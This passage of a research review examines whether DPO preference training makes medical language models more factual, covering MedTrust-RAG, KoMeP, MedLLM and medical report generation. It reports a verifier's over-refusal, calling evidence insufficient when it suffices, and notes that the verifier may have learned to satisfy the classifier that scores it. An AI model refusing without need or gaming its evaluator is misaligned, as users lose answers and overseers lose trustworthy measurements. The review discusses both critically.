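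DPO trains the verifier. The chosen texts come from GPT-4 and include justified statements that the evidence is insufficient. The team kept GPT-4's reasoning only if a separate model could reach the correct answer from it. The rejected texts, mostly by the much smaller Qwen3-4B, have one of four faults:

| Fault | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | The documents do not support the reasoning |
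| Missing answer | The reasoning leaves out what is needed to reach the correct option |
| Over-refusal | The verifier calls the evidence insufficient when it is sufficient |
| Misattribution | The reasoning cites documents that do not support it |

With more than 17,000 training examples, the team compared DPO with SFT on three sets of exam questions.

| Model and training | MedMCQA | MedQA | MMLU-Med |
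|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 54.7% | 63.1% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DPO | 57.5% | 62.3% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 62.8% | 68.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 63.6% | 70.1% | 84.3% |

DPO did better than SFT in five of the six comparisons. The exception was Llama on MedQA, where accuracy was 0.8 points lower with DPO. That difference could easily be chance, but it contradicts the paper's statement that DPO improved results on every benchmark.

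The written reasoning changed more. Faulty reasoning on MedQA fell from 57.9% to 43.0%, and over-refusal on MedMCQA fell from 63.3% to 49.1%. Reasoning that left out the answer fell by 6.7 points on MMLU-Med and 8.1 on MedQA. DPO made the verifier decline less often because the rejected texts included unjustified refusals. The opposite happened in many of the experiments on biographies, which supports the view that the labels determine how readily a model answers.

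A good multiple-choice score is poor evidence that the accompanying explanation is sound. Using the untrained model as the verifier lowered MedQA accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, although its reasoning was faulty much more often. Even after DPO, 43% of the reasoning on MedQA failed the check, while the two systems chose the correct option for 62% and 70% of the questions.

The size of the improvement in the reasoning is uncertain, because Ning and colleagues used the same entailment model (a classifier that judges whether one text supports another) to help select the rejected texts and to count the errors. They may have trained the verifier partly to score well with that classifier. The verifier may also have partly learned style, since the training pairs contrast GPT-4's writing with a small model's. The error rates measure faithfulness to the retrieved documents, and a faithful claim can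 still be medically wrong.

### KoMeP and the Korean medical exams

In *Advancing Korean Medical Large Language Models*, Seo, Park and colleagues used DAHL scores to build KoMeP, a Korean preference dataset. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B, answered 8,573 biomedical exam questions. The team extracted 5,551 pairs from these answers, in which the chosen answer had the higher DAHL score.

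They then trained five models on the pairs with two methods, DPO and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which combines imitation of the chosen answer with a preference term and needs no reference model. DPO consistently improved results on KorMedMCQA, a Korean set of multiple-choice medical questions, while ORPO's results were inconsistent. With DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's score increased by 43.96%, which appears to be a relative increase. An increase of that size would bring a model from 30% accuracy to about 43%, or from 50% to about 72%.

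Training on English pairs also helped on the Korean test, especially for models that work best in English, such as Gemma-2. Training on Korean pairs helped less on English tests. The transfer from English is encouraging for languages with little medical preference data, but both the training and the tests were medical, so this result doesn't show whether training on general topics would help with medical answers.

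KoMeP's reported gains come from a test that only required the models to pick an option, so they don't show that the models make fewer false claims when they write, even though DAHL scores determined which answer in each training pair was preferred. Part of the increase may also come from learning how to answer. GPT-4o scored highest in the original DAHL tests, where most of the other models had no instruction tuning, so many of KoMeP's pairs may contain a well-organised reply and a rambling one. Seo and colleagues also report mixed results from instruction tuning on the dataset, which they attribute to problems with its format.

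### Wider margins, small gains

DPO can meet its training objective without making a model much more accurate, even on multiple-choice questions. In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a medical model with only 0.1 billion parameters. For DPO, they paired each correct exam answer with every incorrect one. The margin they report is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of an incorrect one, which differs from the margin in the DPO loss.

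| | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin | 0.104 | 0.540 |
| MedMCQA accuracy | 33.9% | 34.9% |
| MedQA accuracy | 26.6% | 28.1% |
| PubMedQA accuracy | 57.9% | 58.2% |
| MMLU accuracy | 29.7% | 32.4% |
| Average accuracy | 37.0% | 38.4% |

The correct answer went from about 11% more probable than an incorrect one, on average, to about 72% more probable. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 points. (The paper's text mentions a slight drop on MMLU, but its table shows the largest gain there.)

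The average margin can grow without the model answering more questions correctly. Suppose a test has two questions, and the model's margins are +0.5 and −0.3, which average 0.1. If training raises the first margin to +1.4 and leaves the second unchanged, the average rises to 0.55, but the model still gets only one question right. Rahman and colleagues similarly conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make more than it added knowledge.

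Results from earlier stages of training support the same conclusion. As the model read more medical text, its perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token) roughly halved, but its accuracy on medical questions hardly changed. It had learned to predict medical language without learning many more of the facts needed to answer the questions, and preference pairs could do little to supply them. A model this small may behave differently from one with billions of parameters. Rahman and colleagues also acknowledge that their method of comparing probabilities does not assess free-form writing.

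Experiments outside medicine suggest that training on short answers can damage long ones. FAITH, one method that Amatya and colleagues retested, uses reinforcement learning on short factual questions. It first trains the model to imitate brief reference answers, then rewards any prediction that appears inside the reference. Both stages favour short answers, and when the team gave the trained model long-form prompts, it answered with a single word. KnowRL also trains on short questions, but it made long answers wordy and imprecise. A medical model trained on exam options might develop similar problems, which only a test of its written answers would reveal.

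### Indirect evidence from medical images

Some researchers use DPO to train models that write reports on X-rays and other scans. Their work is only indirect evidence about answers to patients' questions, because the facts in a report should come from the image rather than the model's memory.

According to *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026), applying DPO to whole reports misses clinically important differences. Reports mix important findings with medically insignificant variations in wording. For example, one report might state "No pleural effusion. Heart size is normal", and another "The cardiac silhouette is unremarkable, with a small pleural effusion". Both describe a normal heart in different words, but only the second reports fluid around the lung. An ordinary DPO update can lower its loss through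 the difference in wording as easily as through the difference in findings.

Earlier methods tried to choose better preference pairs by retrieving contrasting reports from the training data, giving clinically relevant pairs more weight, or ranking the model's own reports with an automatic metric. None of these removes irrelevant wording from the comparison. Written medical answers have the same problem, since two replies can recommend the same dose in different words or different doses in almost the same words. This is a reason to try sentence- or span-level training on medical text, but it doesn't show that the training would work.

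### What separates the successes from the failures

The table lists the text experiments by the question they address.

| Study | Training data | Test format | Judge | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical training, medical answers** | | | | | |
| Tian and colleagues | Sampled medical answers, ranked against Wikipedia | Written answers | Claim checker, with a human check for Llama 1 | SFT | Llama 2's false facts fell from 6.2 to 3.0 per answer |
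| Jeong and colleagues | The model's own answers, ranked against references | Written answers | BioBERT, and FActScore with GPT-3.5 | Untrained model | All 25 factuality scores rose; FActScore fell after SFT, then rose with DPO |
| Tanna and Jindal | Correct exam option against a random wrong one | Written exam answers | Text match | SFT | DPO worse for two models, better for one |
| Savage and colleagues | Clinical task data | Four clinical tasks | Task scores | SFT | DPO better on three complex tasks, no gain on classification |
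| **General training, medical answers** | | | | | |
| Tian and colleagues | Sampled biographies | Written answers | Claim checker | Model before training | False facts 6.69 before, 6.66 after |
| **Multiple choice** | | | | | |
| Ning and colleagues | GPT-4's reasoning against faulty reasoning | Multiple choice and cited reasoning | Answer key, and entailment model | SFT | Accuracy higher in five of six comparisons; most reasoning errors less common |
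| Seo and colleagues | Five models' answers, ranked by DAHL | Multiple choice | Answer key | ORPO | Consistent gains with DPO, inconsistent with ORPO |
| Rahman and colleagues | Correct exam option against each wrong one | Multiple choice by probability | Answer key | SFT | Margin 5.2 times as wide, accuracy up 1.4 points |

FactTune and OLAPH provide the best evidence that the training makes written answers more accurate. Both ranked several full-length answers to the same question by comparing them with reference material, and both tested the model on the kind of question it had trained on. Training on pairs of exam options gave the weakest results. Such pairs teach a model which of two short phrases is correct, but they don't train it to avoid the errors it makes when writing a paragraph.

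MedTrust-RAG did fairly well with text from other models, although answers from other models caused problems in some of the biography experiments. MedTrust-RAG probably avoided these problems because its verifier has the evidence in its prompt and does not need to recall it.

These explanations remain tentative because no study in the table changed only the source of the training pairs. The studies also judged answers differently. FactTune, OLAPH and MedTrust-RAG each used a measure that had also helped to choose the training pairs, which makes success easier to report, while Tanna and Jindal compared answers with a fixed key. The human check of FactTune and the separate FActScore test of OLAPH are therefore stronger evidence than the larger headline gains.

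Most of the starting models were also small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and some could barely write a medical answer before training. GPT-4o scored between 65.6 and 85.9 on MedLFQA without this training, and only one of the 25 scores after a step of OLAPH reached that range. The models trained with OLAPH probably learned, in part, how to write a complete answer, which a stronger model can already do.
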